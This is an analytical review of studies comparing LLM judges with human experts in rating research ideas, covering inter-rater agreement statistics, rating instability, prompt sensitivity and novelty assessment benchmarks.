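The third expert's expected result follows from the correlation between the first two. Put each expert's grades on a scale with a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between any two experts. The third expert's covariance with each of the others is r, so the covariance with their average is also r. The average has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2r) / 4, or (1 + r) / 2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

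third expert's correlation with the average = r / √((1 + r) / 2)

For r = 0.56, this is 0.56 / √0.78, or about 0.63. A judge that scores 0.56 against the average therefore does worse than a human, although it appears to match one. The best judge in the IdeaScientist test scored 0.59, slightly below the human level, but 50 proposals are too few to establish a gap of 0.04.

The variance of the average of k experts' scores is (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. The table applies this formula to two more studies. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three doctoral students rated 20 ideas on language processing. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with the average of 16 experts.

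| Human average | Correlation between two people | Expected for one more person | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 experts, 50 research proposals | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51–0.59 |
| 3 doctoral students, 20 research ideas | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 16 experts, managerial decisions | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

In the managerial study, the correct standard is more than twice the correlation between two experts, but the judge still exceeds it easily. In other cases, whether the judge does as well as an expert depends on which standard is used. In the evaluation of *InsightPro*, three experts correlated with one another at 0.57 on 72 ideas, and GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts at 0.59. If 0.59 is its average correlation with the individual experts, it did as well as a human expert. If 0.59 is its correlation with their average grade, it did worse, because a fourth expert would be expected to reach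 0.67.

The formula assumes that all the experts are equally good and make independent errors, but it can work well on real ratings. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used an equivalent version on recordings of English learners, each rated by about 80 people. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the average, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

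A study with enough raters can measure the standard directly by comparing each person with the average of the others. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5 matched the group average better than 29 of 36 people did. With only a few experts, it is simpler to treat the judge as one more rater, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) does. The judge's average agreement with individual experts can then be compared fairly with the agreement between pairs of experts.

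*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used this kind of comparison on reports by automated research programs. The judge agreed with 68% of individual experts' choices, more often than two experts agreed with each other. But the test had only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval is 54% to 80%.

Matching the rate at which experts agree with each other means less when that rate is low. If two experts choose different ideas from a pair, even a coin toss will match one of them. *Beyond correlation* (2024) found that judges seemed to approximate the majority of human annotators largely because the human labels were noisy. Where people agreed with one another, the judges clearly fell short of them. It therefore helps to measure a judge separately on the ideas that experts agreed about. Si and colleagues add that a judge relying on irrelevant features of the text could still match or exceed human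 agreement by being more consistent than people.

### When experts disagree with their own earlier ratings

Some disagreement between experts comes from lasting differences in their standards. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected expert scores for about 300 product ideas. The experts' agreement on exact scores was often close to zero. They appeared to agree more on which ideas were above their own median, but on the measure used, two people who each picked half the ideas at random would overlap by about a third. Tests with model judges gave clearer evidence of lasting differences. On most criteria, judges shown examples of one expert's past scores predicted that expert's scores better than judges shown other experts' scores. An average of several experts' scores may therefore not represent the standards of any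 of them.

Experts also rate the same idea differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a language model had written six of the ideas. The seventh came from a published paper in the researcher's field and was the same on both occasions, though the researchers did not know it would be repeated. They gave each idea an overall rating and eight narrower ones, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

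The overall rating of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). Because the interval includes zero, the study does not establish that the researchers' standards drifted in one direction, despite the paper's title. Individual ratings changed a great deal, with a test–retest reliability of only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings both times. By the study's calculation, one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. Ratings of originality were more stable than ratings of clarity, with weighted kappas of 0.60 and 0.28.

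If ratings have a reliability of 0.59, even a judge that perfectly predicted each researcher's settled opinion would correlate with the ratings at only about √0.59, or 0.77. Two different people in the ResearchAgent study reached an agreement of 0.83 on problems. The studies used different statistics, and the repeated ideas at Duke all came from published papers, so they probably varied less in quality. Even so, the gap is another reason to suspect that the differences between ResearchAgent's three versions raised the agreement.

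Unstable ratings can also make a judge seem to have improved. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model judge to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the model-written ideas for the second. The researchers rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the first, but the repeated idea also rose by 0.44 points, though its text had not changed. After subtracting each person's change on that idea, Zhang and colleagues found a difference of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement is still possible. Including an idea that the experts have already rated makes this correction possible and adds only about four minutes, since the surveys took 20 to 30 minutes for seven ideas.

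## What tests against experts have found, from GPT-4o to the judges of 2026

Four studies have compared GPT-4o's verdicts on research ideas with those of reviewers or other experts. GPT-4o agreed with the experts between 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and 71%. The highest figure comes from *Chain of Ideas* (2024), which introduced an idea-writing program and used GPT-4o to compare the program's ideas with those of its rivals. The most recent figure comes from *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which took the right answers from conference review scores.

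| Study | Task | Right answers from | GPT-4o | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Separate the best quarter of ideas from the worst | 2–4 reviewers per idea | 50.0% by grades, 45.0% by comparisons | 53.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| *Chain of Ideas* | Pick the better of two ideas | 10 researchers | 70.8% | 70.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Chen and colleagues | Pick the better of two ideas | 105 researchers | 59.5% | 72.6% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
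| Wang and colleagues, LigBench | Pick the better of two papers' ideas | Conference review scores | 54.9% | 82.0% (GPT-5) |

Guessing would score about 50% in each study, or less in *Chain of Ideas* if its figure includes ties.

### A test that reviewers also found hard

The least favourable result comes from Si and colleagues. Their 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. GPT-4o scored the ideas using the same review criteria and put exactly half of them in the correct group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 51.7% with scores and 53.3% with comparisons. The reviewing component of AI Scientist, an automated research program, reached 43.3%.

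All five figures are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the test used about 60 ideas. That fits the size of the study, which had 130 different ideas, two quarters of which would be 65. With 60 ideas, the margin of error is nearly 13 points, so GPT-4o's true accuracy with scores could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%, and Claude's with comparisons from about 41% to 66%. The test is too small to rank the judges or to show that they were worse than the reviewers, who agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. But the results make it unlikely that any of the judges would have reached 70% on a larger sample.

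The reviews also limited how well any judge could do. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, 56.1% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12 between two reviewers. With just over two reviews per idea on average, even a judge that knew what a very large panel would think of each idea would have been right only about 75% of the time, and one additional reviewer would have been right about 59% of the time.

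GPT-4o and Claude scored 16 and 18 points lower in these comparisons than when they picked accepted conference papers from pairs. The reviewers were also 16 points less consistent here than at the conference. The measures are not identical, but much of the models' drop is probably because untested ideas are hard for anyone to rank.

*Chain of Ideas* cites Si and colleagues as evidence that models rank ideas better than they score them. But on the new ideas, GPT-4o's comparisons did slightly worse than its scores, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

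There is also some evidence that a human could choose better than Claude. The 49 ideas that one of the researchers picked by hand got an average overall score of 5.32 out of 10 from reviewers, against 4.83 for the 49 that Claude ranked highest. Because 17 ideas were on both lists, the gap comes from the other 32 on each, where the hand-picked ideas scored about 0.75 points higher. This gap is only just large enough to rule out chance, and it reflects one person's judgment.

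### How unequal systems raise agreement

For *Chain of Ideas*, ten AI researchers chose recent papers that interested them, which gave 50 topics. Five programs, all running on GPT-4o, each wrote an idea for every topic, and the idea from the real paper was added as a sixth. The researchers and GPT-4o then compared the ideas in pairs, and GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers most often on clarity (76.3%) and least often on novelty (66.5%).

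The six sources differed widely in quality. On the experiment designs that accompanied the ideas, the researchers' choices gave the real papers an Elo rating of 1,120 and AI Scientist 794. AI Scientist was easy to beat because it was built to write whole papers from existing code, and the study used only its ideation part. GPT-4o matched the researchers on 73.0% of the designs, but according to the Elo formula, a judge that ignored the text and always chose the higher-rated source would match them on about 69%.

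The same calculation applies to Ideation Arena, by Chen and colleagues, which compared 24 systems whose ratings ranged from 675 to 1,294. Always choosing the higher-rated system would match the experts on about 72% of random pairs. The best of the 14 judges scored 72.6%.

The judges did not know which system had written each idea, so they had to judge quality from the text. But the differences in quality may have been obvious. Chen and colleagues found that the weakest systems often wrote something closer to an abstract than a proposal, with general terms in place of definitions and no analysis of the problem. A judge could do well by recognising these and still be unable to choose between two complete proposals.

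Si and colleagues' judges could not use this shortcut. Their ideas came from human experts and a single program, in a common format and style. Knowing the source would have helped very little, because the average overall scores were close, at 4.69 for the human ideas and 4.83 for the program's top-ranked ones. The lack of this shortcut probably explains much of the gap between the 70.8% in *Chain of Ideas* and the 45.0% for GPT-4o's comparisons here.

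### What Ideation Arena found about GPT-4o and its successors

Ideation Arena is the largest test of full proposals. Each system read the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a published paper, then proposed a new method. In total, 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 comparisons on topics within their expertise, without looking up other papers. They judged overall quality by choosing the idea they would rather spend time and resources on.

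The table's first two columns show how often GPT-4o and the best judge on each criterion matched the experts. The last two show how often the experts and the judges chose the longer proposal when the two systems had similar ratings.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | Best judge | Experts chose longer | Judges chose longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 59.5% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 60.0% | 68.5% | 52.8% | 58.8% |
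| Feasibility | 55.7% | 64.6% | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Significance | 56.3% | 65.7% | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 58.8% | 69.3% | 58.7% | 58.1% |

GPT-4o came last on every criterion except feasibility, where OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse. Feasibility was the hardest criterion for the judges overall, and only three of the 14 scored above 60% on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that models struggle to spot weak methods in plausible-sounding proposals. A judge is therefore likely to be less reliable at deciding which ideas a laboratory can carry out than its score for overall quality suggests.

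Length does not seem to have caused most of the errors. The experts also tended to favor longer proposals, and the judges' tendency was only three points stronger on overall quality. It was about six points stronger on novelty and significance, where the judges may have counted extra text as a bigger contribution.

Order mattered much more for GPT-4o. In the order-swap test, for which 11 of the judges repeated 500 comparisons, it kept only 45% of its verdicts, yet its accuracy hardly changed, at 62.6% in the original order and 60.9% after the swap. When a judge reverses its choice, it is right once and wrong once, so those pairs contribute an accuracy of 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs where it kept its verdict must then have been about

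(0.6175 − 0.55 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.76

where 0.6175 is its average over both orders. The calculation assumes that GPT-4o rarely called a tie. The stable verdicts probably fell on easier pairs, but 76% is still useful to know. Anyone rereading an old GPT-4o evaluation that saved the verdicts from both orders can put considerably more trust in those that stayed the same.

The decimal places in the scores make the ranking of the newer judges look more dependable than it is. Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat Claude 4.5 Opus by about four points on the full set, but lost to it by nearly four on the 500 repeated comparisons, averaged over both orders. GPT-4o came last both times.

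The experts gave the highest rating to ideas by GPT-5.1, but it ranked ninth as a judge. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ranked tenth at writing ideas.

### Whether the best judge matched a second expert

Chen and colleagues also report that two experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. This figure and Gemini's 72.6% may have been calculated under different rules, so the gap between them may not mean that the judge is much better than a human.

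The judges receive half a point whenever the expert called a tie, so random guessing would score 50.6%. The paper also describes ties as half votes in the human agreement figure of 56.8%, but doesn't make clear whether the calculation is the same. If 56.8% is instead the share of identical verdicts, with a tie as a third option, two people choosing verdicts at random, each at its usual rate, would agree only about 41% of the time.

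The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the same overlapping judgments, which is inconsistent with the published 56.8% rate of identical verdicts under the ordinary definitions. Like kappa, alpha corrects agreement for chance, but it also works with more than two raters. At the benchmark's usual rate of ties, 56.8% identical verdicts would give an alpha of about 0.27, and an alpha of 0.61 would require about 77% identical verdicts.

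The best judge is well ahead of a second expert if the 56.8% figure is right, but probably behind if the alpha is right. Recalculating both human and model agreement from the released votes, on the same pairs and with one rule for ties, would show which is the case. The paper calls its results comparable to the 56.1% from Si and colleagues, but 56.8% does not confirm that figure, because the earlier one came from separating the best quarter of ideas from the worst.

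### Stronger judges on papers and proposals

The clearest improvement since GPT-4o appears in LigBench. Wang and colleagues collected over 11,000 accepted and rejected papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. A model reduced each paper to its aim, main advance, methods and planned experiments, leaving out the results. The judges then compared 269 pairs of papers on similar topics. The better paper in each pair was the one with the higher review score, adjusted for differences between conferences.

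GPT-4o scored 54.9% on overall rating, which is not clearly better than guessing because the margin of error is about six points. GPT-5 scored 82.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 80.6% and GPT-5.2 80.1%. GPT-4o did better on soundness, with 74.7%, but GPT-5 scored 82.6%.

Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the papers and many of their reviews were public and the newer models may have seen them in training. Reviewers assessed about two thirds of the papers in the collection after GPT-4o came out. Summaries of finished papers also differ from untested ideas, because the researchers already knew which methods had worked and usually dropped those that had not.

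But memory is unlikely to explain everything. Wang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 15,000 other pairs, with explanations written by a larger model. The smaller one improved from 51.4% to 71.4% on overall rating. None of the test papers appeared in this additional training, so something in the summaries must help predict review scores. In a separate check on 100 pairs of ideas, model verdicts matched those of doctoral-level AI researchers 71% of the time on overall rating, 79% on contribution and 73% on soundness.

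GPT-5 also erred mainly on close pairs. When it chose the wrong paper on overall rating, the two papers' scores differed by an average of only 0.11 on a five-point scale. Another set of reviewers might well have reversed many of those pairs, so 100% accuracy would not be a realistic target.

In *InsightPro*, a much newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded untested ideas, and its grades correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Six systems, all built on GPT-6 Astra, each wrote one idea in each of 12 areas of AI research, for a total of 72. The experts did not know which system had written each idea. Agreement with the experts rose with the strength of the judge model, and the weakest of the five judges, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. But in Ideation Arena the models that wrote the best ideas were not the best judges, so this pattern may not hold among models that are all fairly strong.

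Unequal systems are less of a concern here than in *Chain of Ideas*, because the four rival systems in the sample were those that the model judges had scored highest. A correlation of 0.59 is therefore more impressive than it would be if one system were obviously worse than the others. But with 72 ideas, the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.59 runs from about 0.42 to 0.72, which includes results clearly better and clearly worse than the 0.57 between experts.

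Soundness was the hardest criterion for the experts and for every judge, and the only one on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. One reason may be that the soundness grade depends on how fully an idea is written up as well as on the idea itself. *InsightPro* expanded short idea cards into detailed plans while keeping the central idea fixed. For the multi-agent version of the program, the average soundness grade from two model judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while contribution barely changed and importance fell slightly. The extra detail may have raised the soundness grade by repairing real gaps in the argument.

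*IdeaScientist* gives similar results with fewer experts. Its best judge had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' average. The interval around that figure, about 0.37 to 0.75, includes the 0.63 expected of a third expert.

The same study also compared the judge's scores for whole programs with human preferences. The main judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the trained version of IdeaScientist an overall score of 74.6 and its closest rival, DeepScientist, 60.6. Two people then compared proposals on 50 papers without seeing the program names. Their preference for IdeaScientist was statistically significant against every outside program except DeepScientist. The judge therefore identified the closest rival correctly, but the 14-point lead it gave IdeaScientist looks too large. Most of that lead came from novelty, where IdeaScientist scored 68.8 and DeepScientist 43.8. Their scores for proposal quality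 were only about three points apart, at 80.4 and 77.5.

### When every rating comes from a different scientist

Newer judges did much worse in the largest study, which used short hypotheses instead of full proposals. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. Twenty-six models proposed hypotheses for the question behind each paper, and the paper's author rated five of the hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

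Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini with web search graded the hypotheses with the same rubric. No judge's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on any criterion. o4-mini did best, and the easiest criterion was the probability that a hypothesis was true. The judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme grades widened the spread of their grades by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

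The study's design probably explains part of the low correlation. Each scientist rated hypotheses about their own paper, so individual standards were not averaged out across a panel. If one scientist is generous and another strict, the correlation falls even when the judge ranks each person's hypotheses correctly. The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, a preference the judge cannot take into account unless it is included in the prompt. Giving the judges a description based on the scientist's own ideas helped in most settings, but not significantly for the version with web search.

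Some scientists rate more generously than others, so Bao and colleagues compared only hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. On 5,000 such pairs, the judges' separate grades still did no better than chance at predicting which hypothesis the scientist considered more novel. The version of o4-mini with web search scored 43%. Its score may be below 50% because it often gave both hypotheses nearly the same grade, and equal grades would count as misses if the test required a winner.

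Comparing the two hypotheses directly raised accuracy to between 53% and 61%. But the judges' choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way. Results from a single prompt can therefore be misleading, and running two or three equivalent wordings is an easy way to check whether the choices depend on the phrasing.

The scientists' preferences were partly predictable. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to score the hypothesis a scientist preferred above the alternative, with a larger gap where the ratings differed more. A version trained on biology predicted unseen preferences correctly 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. In social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%.

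The paper notes that this exceeds the 61.0% agreement between conference reviewers. That figure is a useful reference point, but the two are not directly comparable, because the reviewers assessed papers submitted to 46 conferences, while the model predicted scientists' opinions of short hypotheses about their own work. No second scientist rated the same hypotheses, so the study cannot show whether the trained model predicts a scientist's opinions better than another scientist would.

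Models trained to judge only novelty scored 41–49% on feasibility, no better than guessing. So a laboratory that trains its own judge needs expert preferences on every criterion it plans to use.

It is also unclear how much training would help the latest models. In LigBench, the trained models beat GPT-4o on overall rating, but GPT-5 beat them without such training. The prompted judges in the study by Bao and colleagues are from an earlier generation than GPT-6 Astra, and two of them were small models built for speed. A correlation of 0.35 is therefore a poor estimate of what a judge of late 2026 would achieve on the same hypotheses. Such a judge still might not reach the 0.59 in *InsightPro*, where the ideas were longer and came from a single field.

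### Who ran the test

Most of the favourable results come from researchers who needed the judge to be reliable. *Chain of Ideas*, *IdeaScientist* and *InsightPro* each introduced an idea-writing program and used a model judge to show that the program beat its rivals. LigBench is a scoring system that depends on model comparisons. *Chain of Ideas* also tried three judges and kept GPT-4o because it agreed most closely with the human researchers. Choosing the best of three judges this way tends to make the reported agreement slightly too high.

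Researchers can also have an incentive to find that existing judges do badly. Chen and colleagues offer a benchmark of expert votes, and Bao and colleagues offer a trained alternative to prompted judges. Both would be less needed if those judges did well. Si and colleagues had less reason to want a poor result, since their own program relied on Claude to select its ideas.

The best estimate for GPT-4o is probably the 59.5% from Ideation Arena, which draws on far more experts and comparisons than the other studies of untested ideas and whose researchers did not enter a program of their own. Many of the pairs came from very unequal systems, however, so GPT-4o would probably do worse when choosing among one program's ideas. The evidence for judges as recent as GPT-6 Astra is more encouraging but much more limited. It consists of 72 ideas graded by three experts in a study by the makers of one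 of the programs.

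## Judging novelty, the criterion on which most claims rest

Most programs that write research ideas are meant to produce new ones, so their makers usually report novelty scores. Novelty is harder to judge than the other criteria because it depends on what other people have published. A judge can tell whether a proposal is clear by reading it, and can largely tell whether it is feasible from general knowledge of methods, data and costs. But a single earlier paper can show that a proposed idea is not new, and the judge may never have seen that paper or fail to recall it.

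People also disagree about how much of an idea has to be new. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) counts an idea as novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from those of every paper found in the search. New combinations and new fields of application count too. By this rule, the rewording idea could be novel even if someone had already tested the same method on legal questions instead of trivia, though a conference reviewer would probably call it a minor variation.

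Two experts in the same study sorted 51 ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel, and agreed with a kappa of 0.64. They sometimes relied on papers they knew but had not been given. In a second round, they had to use only the supplied papers and choose between novel and not novel, and the kappa was 0.68.

### Five-point novelty grades

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested judges' novelty grades on ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when its reviewers still gave separate novelty ratings. They kept 1,381 ideas whose reviewers differed by at most one point and converted each idea's average rating to a five-point scale. Each judge received an idea, a description of each grade and about 25 papers that the original submission cited.

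On the 277 test ideas, GPT-5's grades were off by an average of 0.93 points, compared with 0.86 for a judge that gave every idea a 3. GPT-5 also failed to identify any of the 49 ideas that deserved a 1 or a 5. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their grades again clustered at 3 and 4.

The main measure in both studies is macro-F1. For each grade, F1 combines the share of ideas given that grade that deserved it with the share of ideas deserving it that received it. Macro-F1 is the average over the five grades. GPT-5 scored 17.2, Claude Opus 4.5 17.1 and GPT-5.4 15.1. Someone who guessed at random, using each grade as often as the reviewers did, would score about 20. The judges might still have ranked the ideas in a sensible order, since macro-F1 doesn't measure that.

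Schopf and colleagues argue that the models' grades understate their ability to judge novelty, because their explanations resemble the reviewers' reasons. GPT-5.4's explanations included about 76% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. But they also included other points about known work, and these outnumbered all the points the reviewers had made. A judge that lists nearly every overlap with known work will include those that mattered to the reviewers, even if it can't distinguish them from the rest.

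To recover this hidden knowledge, the researchers trained a probe on the internal activations of nine open models. The probe raised macro-F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2, better than any other method they tried but not far above guessing. The explanations are therefore more useful as a list of overlaps for a person to check than as evidence that the model itself judges novelty accurately.

### Research questions that experts found more obvious than the judges did

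*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) simplifies the task by judging only the research question, not the method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that most influenced it, extracted the gaps its authors saw in that work, and wrote out the question the paper addressed. Human checkers sampled 50 of the questions and judged all of them faithful to the papers.

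Six models each read the same earlier work and wrote five questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and whether it addressed a real gap. They scored each question once alone and once with the authors' question and a model's five questions side by side.

GPT-5.5 did best. The table compares the non-obviousness of its highest-scoring question with that of the authors' question. GPT-5.5 wins if both judges score its question higher and loses if either scores it lower.

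| Scoring | GPT-5.5 wins | Tie | GPT-5.5 loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question alone | 27.2% | 59.1% | 13.7% |
| Questions side by side | 49.1% | 36.8% | 14.1% |

Side-by-side scoring broke many of the ties, and almost all of the net gain went to GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 had five questions to the authors' one. If all six were equally good and a judge ranked them at random, one of GPT-5.5's would rank first 83% of the time, so the win rates alone do not show that the judges overrated its questions.

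The stronger evidence comes from 50 pairs of questions that two experts compared without knowing who wrote each question. The experts used the same definition of non-obviousness as the judges.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

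Selecting GPT-5.5's best question probably widened this gap. If the judges' scores determined which of the five questions the experts saw, the judges were comparing the authors' question with the one they had scored highest, whereas the experts had no part in the selection.

The sample is also small. The first expert's preference is clear, but the second preferred the authors' question on 28 pairs and GPT-5.5's on 19, a difference that could be chance. The experts agreed on 60% of pairs, compared with the roughly 49% expected by chance given their overall preferences. The study is fair evidence that the judges leaned towards GPT-5.5 and the experts did not, but poor evidence about which individual questions were less obvious. In another round with 50 questions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, both experts again preferred the authors' questions (62% and 56%), while the judges' preferences were weaker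 than before.

The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too close to the earlier papers. For example, given a paper on the rewording method, a model might generate the question of whether seven wordings work better than five. The paper does not contain the answer, so a judge comparing the two texts may rate the question as original, although any reader could have thought of it. The prompt made this mistake easier to make by instructing the judges to use only the supplied papers.

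The judges could recognise narrow questions when asked directly. On the same 50 pairs, Gemini judged the authors' question less tied to the earlier papers in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. A novelty rubric could easily include a separate question on whether an idea would still matter if the earlier paper did not exist.

### How one sentence changed half the verdicts

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much novelty verdicts depend on how the evaluation is set up. They took papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and used a model to find passages where reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. For the 154 papers in the novel group, most reviewers praised the originality and none disputed it, and the papers ranked in the top tenth of their research area. The 145 papers in the less novel group were the reverse. A human annotator agreed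 with the model's reading of 47 of 50 passages.

Six judges compared ideas from the two groups, then compared the novel ideas with ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated. The researchers changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the format of the ideas or the amount of reasoning. The table shows accuracy for two judges with three prompts, counting ties as half right.

| Question in the prompt | GPT-5.4, human pairs | GPT-5.4, human and generated | Claude Opus 4.6, human pairs | Claude Opus 4.6, human and generated |
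|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more novel, by detailed criteria? | 85.4% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| Which did conference reviewers judge novel? | 85.4% | 94.8% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Which is novel? | 78.2% | 45.8% | 75.6% | 86.0% |

The last two prompts differ mainly in one sentence, which says that reviewers at a top conference had judged one of the ideas novel and the other not. When ties count as wrong, removing this sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the generated ideas by 52.6 percentage points.

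That drop is evidence of instability even if the labels are wrong. It equals 81 of the 154 pairs, so GPT-5.4 must have changed its verdict on at least 81, and it actually did so on 86. Different labels would change the accuracy figures but not the number of changed verdicts, and at most one of the two verdicts on each of those 86 pairs can be right. Random variation probably explains little of this, because each verdict combined six calls to the model.

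A researcher could reasonably measure novelty by asking GPT-4 either to predict what reviewers thought or to give its own opinion. These tasks are not quite the same, as one could argue in GPT-4's defense, but the choice between them would lead the researcher to very different conclusions about the same ideas.

It is less clear which prompt is more accurate. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the paper it was paired with. This is plausible, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each idea in a single attempt, given only the name of a research area. A computer science professor also compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of each idea, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had judged wrongly, and chose the human idea every time. But this is only one person's opinion, and the test contained five times as many pairs.

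The perfect score in the table is also suspicious. Replacing the detailed criteria with the question about conference reviewers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 88.0% to 100% when one idea was generated, but only from 82.8% to 84.1% when both were human. The mention of reviewers' verdicts may have led the judge to pick out the real conference paper instead of the more novel idea. The effect remained when all the ideas were put into the same format, though a shared format cannot hide differences in content.

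No wording worked best for every judge. When judges assessed single ideas, removing a warning against trivial combinations of known methods improved GPT-5.4 but made Claude Opus 4.6 worse. In comparisons involving generated ideas, removing the warning made all six judges worse.

The test most relevant to comparing two idea-writing programs used no labels. The six judges compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, and changing the prompt altered between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Claude Opus 4.5 won between 38% and 67% of pairs against Sonnet 4.5, depending on the prompt. Ties did not count as wins, so 38% does not necessarily mean that Opus lost more pairs than it won, but reporting only one of these numbers would be misleading. With the GPT judges, the win rate moved by at most 7.1 percentage points.

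### Giving the judge related papers

If a judge does not know the literature, the obvious remedy is to search it and put the results in the prompt. Shahid and colleagues built Idea Novelty Checker to do this. A model turns the idea into search queries, and a scholarly search engine returns papers and matching passages. The program keeps the 100 papers whose text is most similar to the idea. A model then picks the ten that best match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application, and another model call compares the idea with those ten.

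Sternlicht and colleagues used a simpler version that gave judges five abstracts from before the conference deadline. The abstracts helped some judges, by up to 16 points in pairwise comparisons, but made little difference to others. Weak searching does not seem to be the main reason some judges gained little. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on single ideas, where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost.

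Idea Novelty Checker did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt, even though Shahid and three others who built it also worked on this study. Part of the reason may be that it counts any difference from earlier work as novel, while the labels came from reviewers at a demanding conference. It did much better on the novel ideas than on the others, as one would expect with such a generous definition.

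The researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had been right without related papers and wrong with them, to see how the papers could mislead a judge. In some, GPT-5.4 became too harsh. For example, one idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, and a reviewer had praised the combination. GPT-5.4 at first called it a new synthesis, but after reading a paper on each method, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

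In other cases, the papers made GPT-5.4 too lenient. It had described a generated proposal for modelling taste and smell as a broad combination of known components. After it received five related papers, none of which covered the whole proposal, it judged the proposal novel, even though a paper outside those five could have covered it. The prompt probably encouraged this by asking about novelty relative to the papers provided.

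Some evaluations rely less on the judge and more on a numerical measure of similarity. LigBench, by Wang and colleagues, calculates novelty as

novelty = 0.7 × score from similarity to retrieved papers + 0.3 × judge's estimate

Wang and colleagues give similarity the larger weight because they consider it more objective. Similarity scores are repeatable, but they measure distance from earlier papers, which is not the same as novelty. In RQ-Bench, the authors' questions were closer to the earlier papers than GPT-5.5's on two similarity measures, so a formula that rewards distance would have favoured GPT-5.5. Yet the experts found the authors' questions less obvious.

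### Copying that reviewers missed

A related paper is most useful for judging novelty when the idea is a disguised copy of it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' program, four examples that Si's team had published, and ten papers by AI Scientist.

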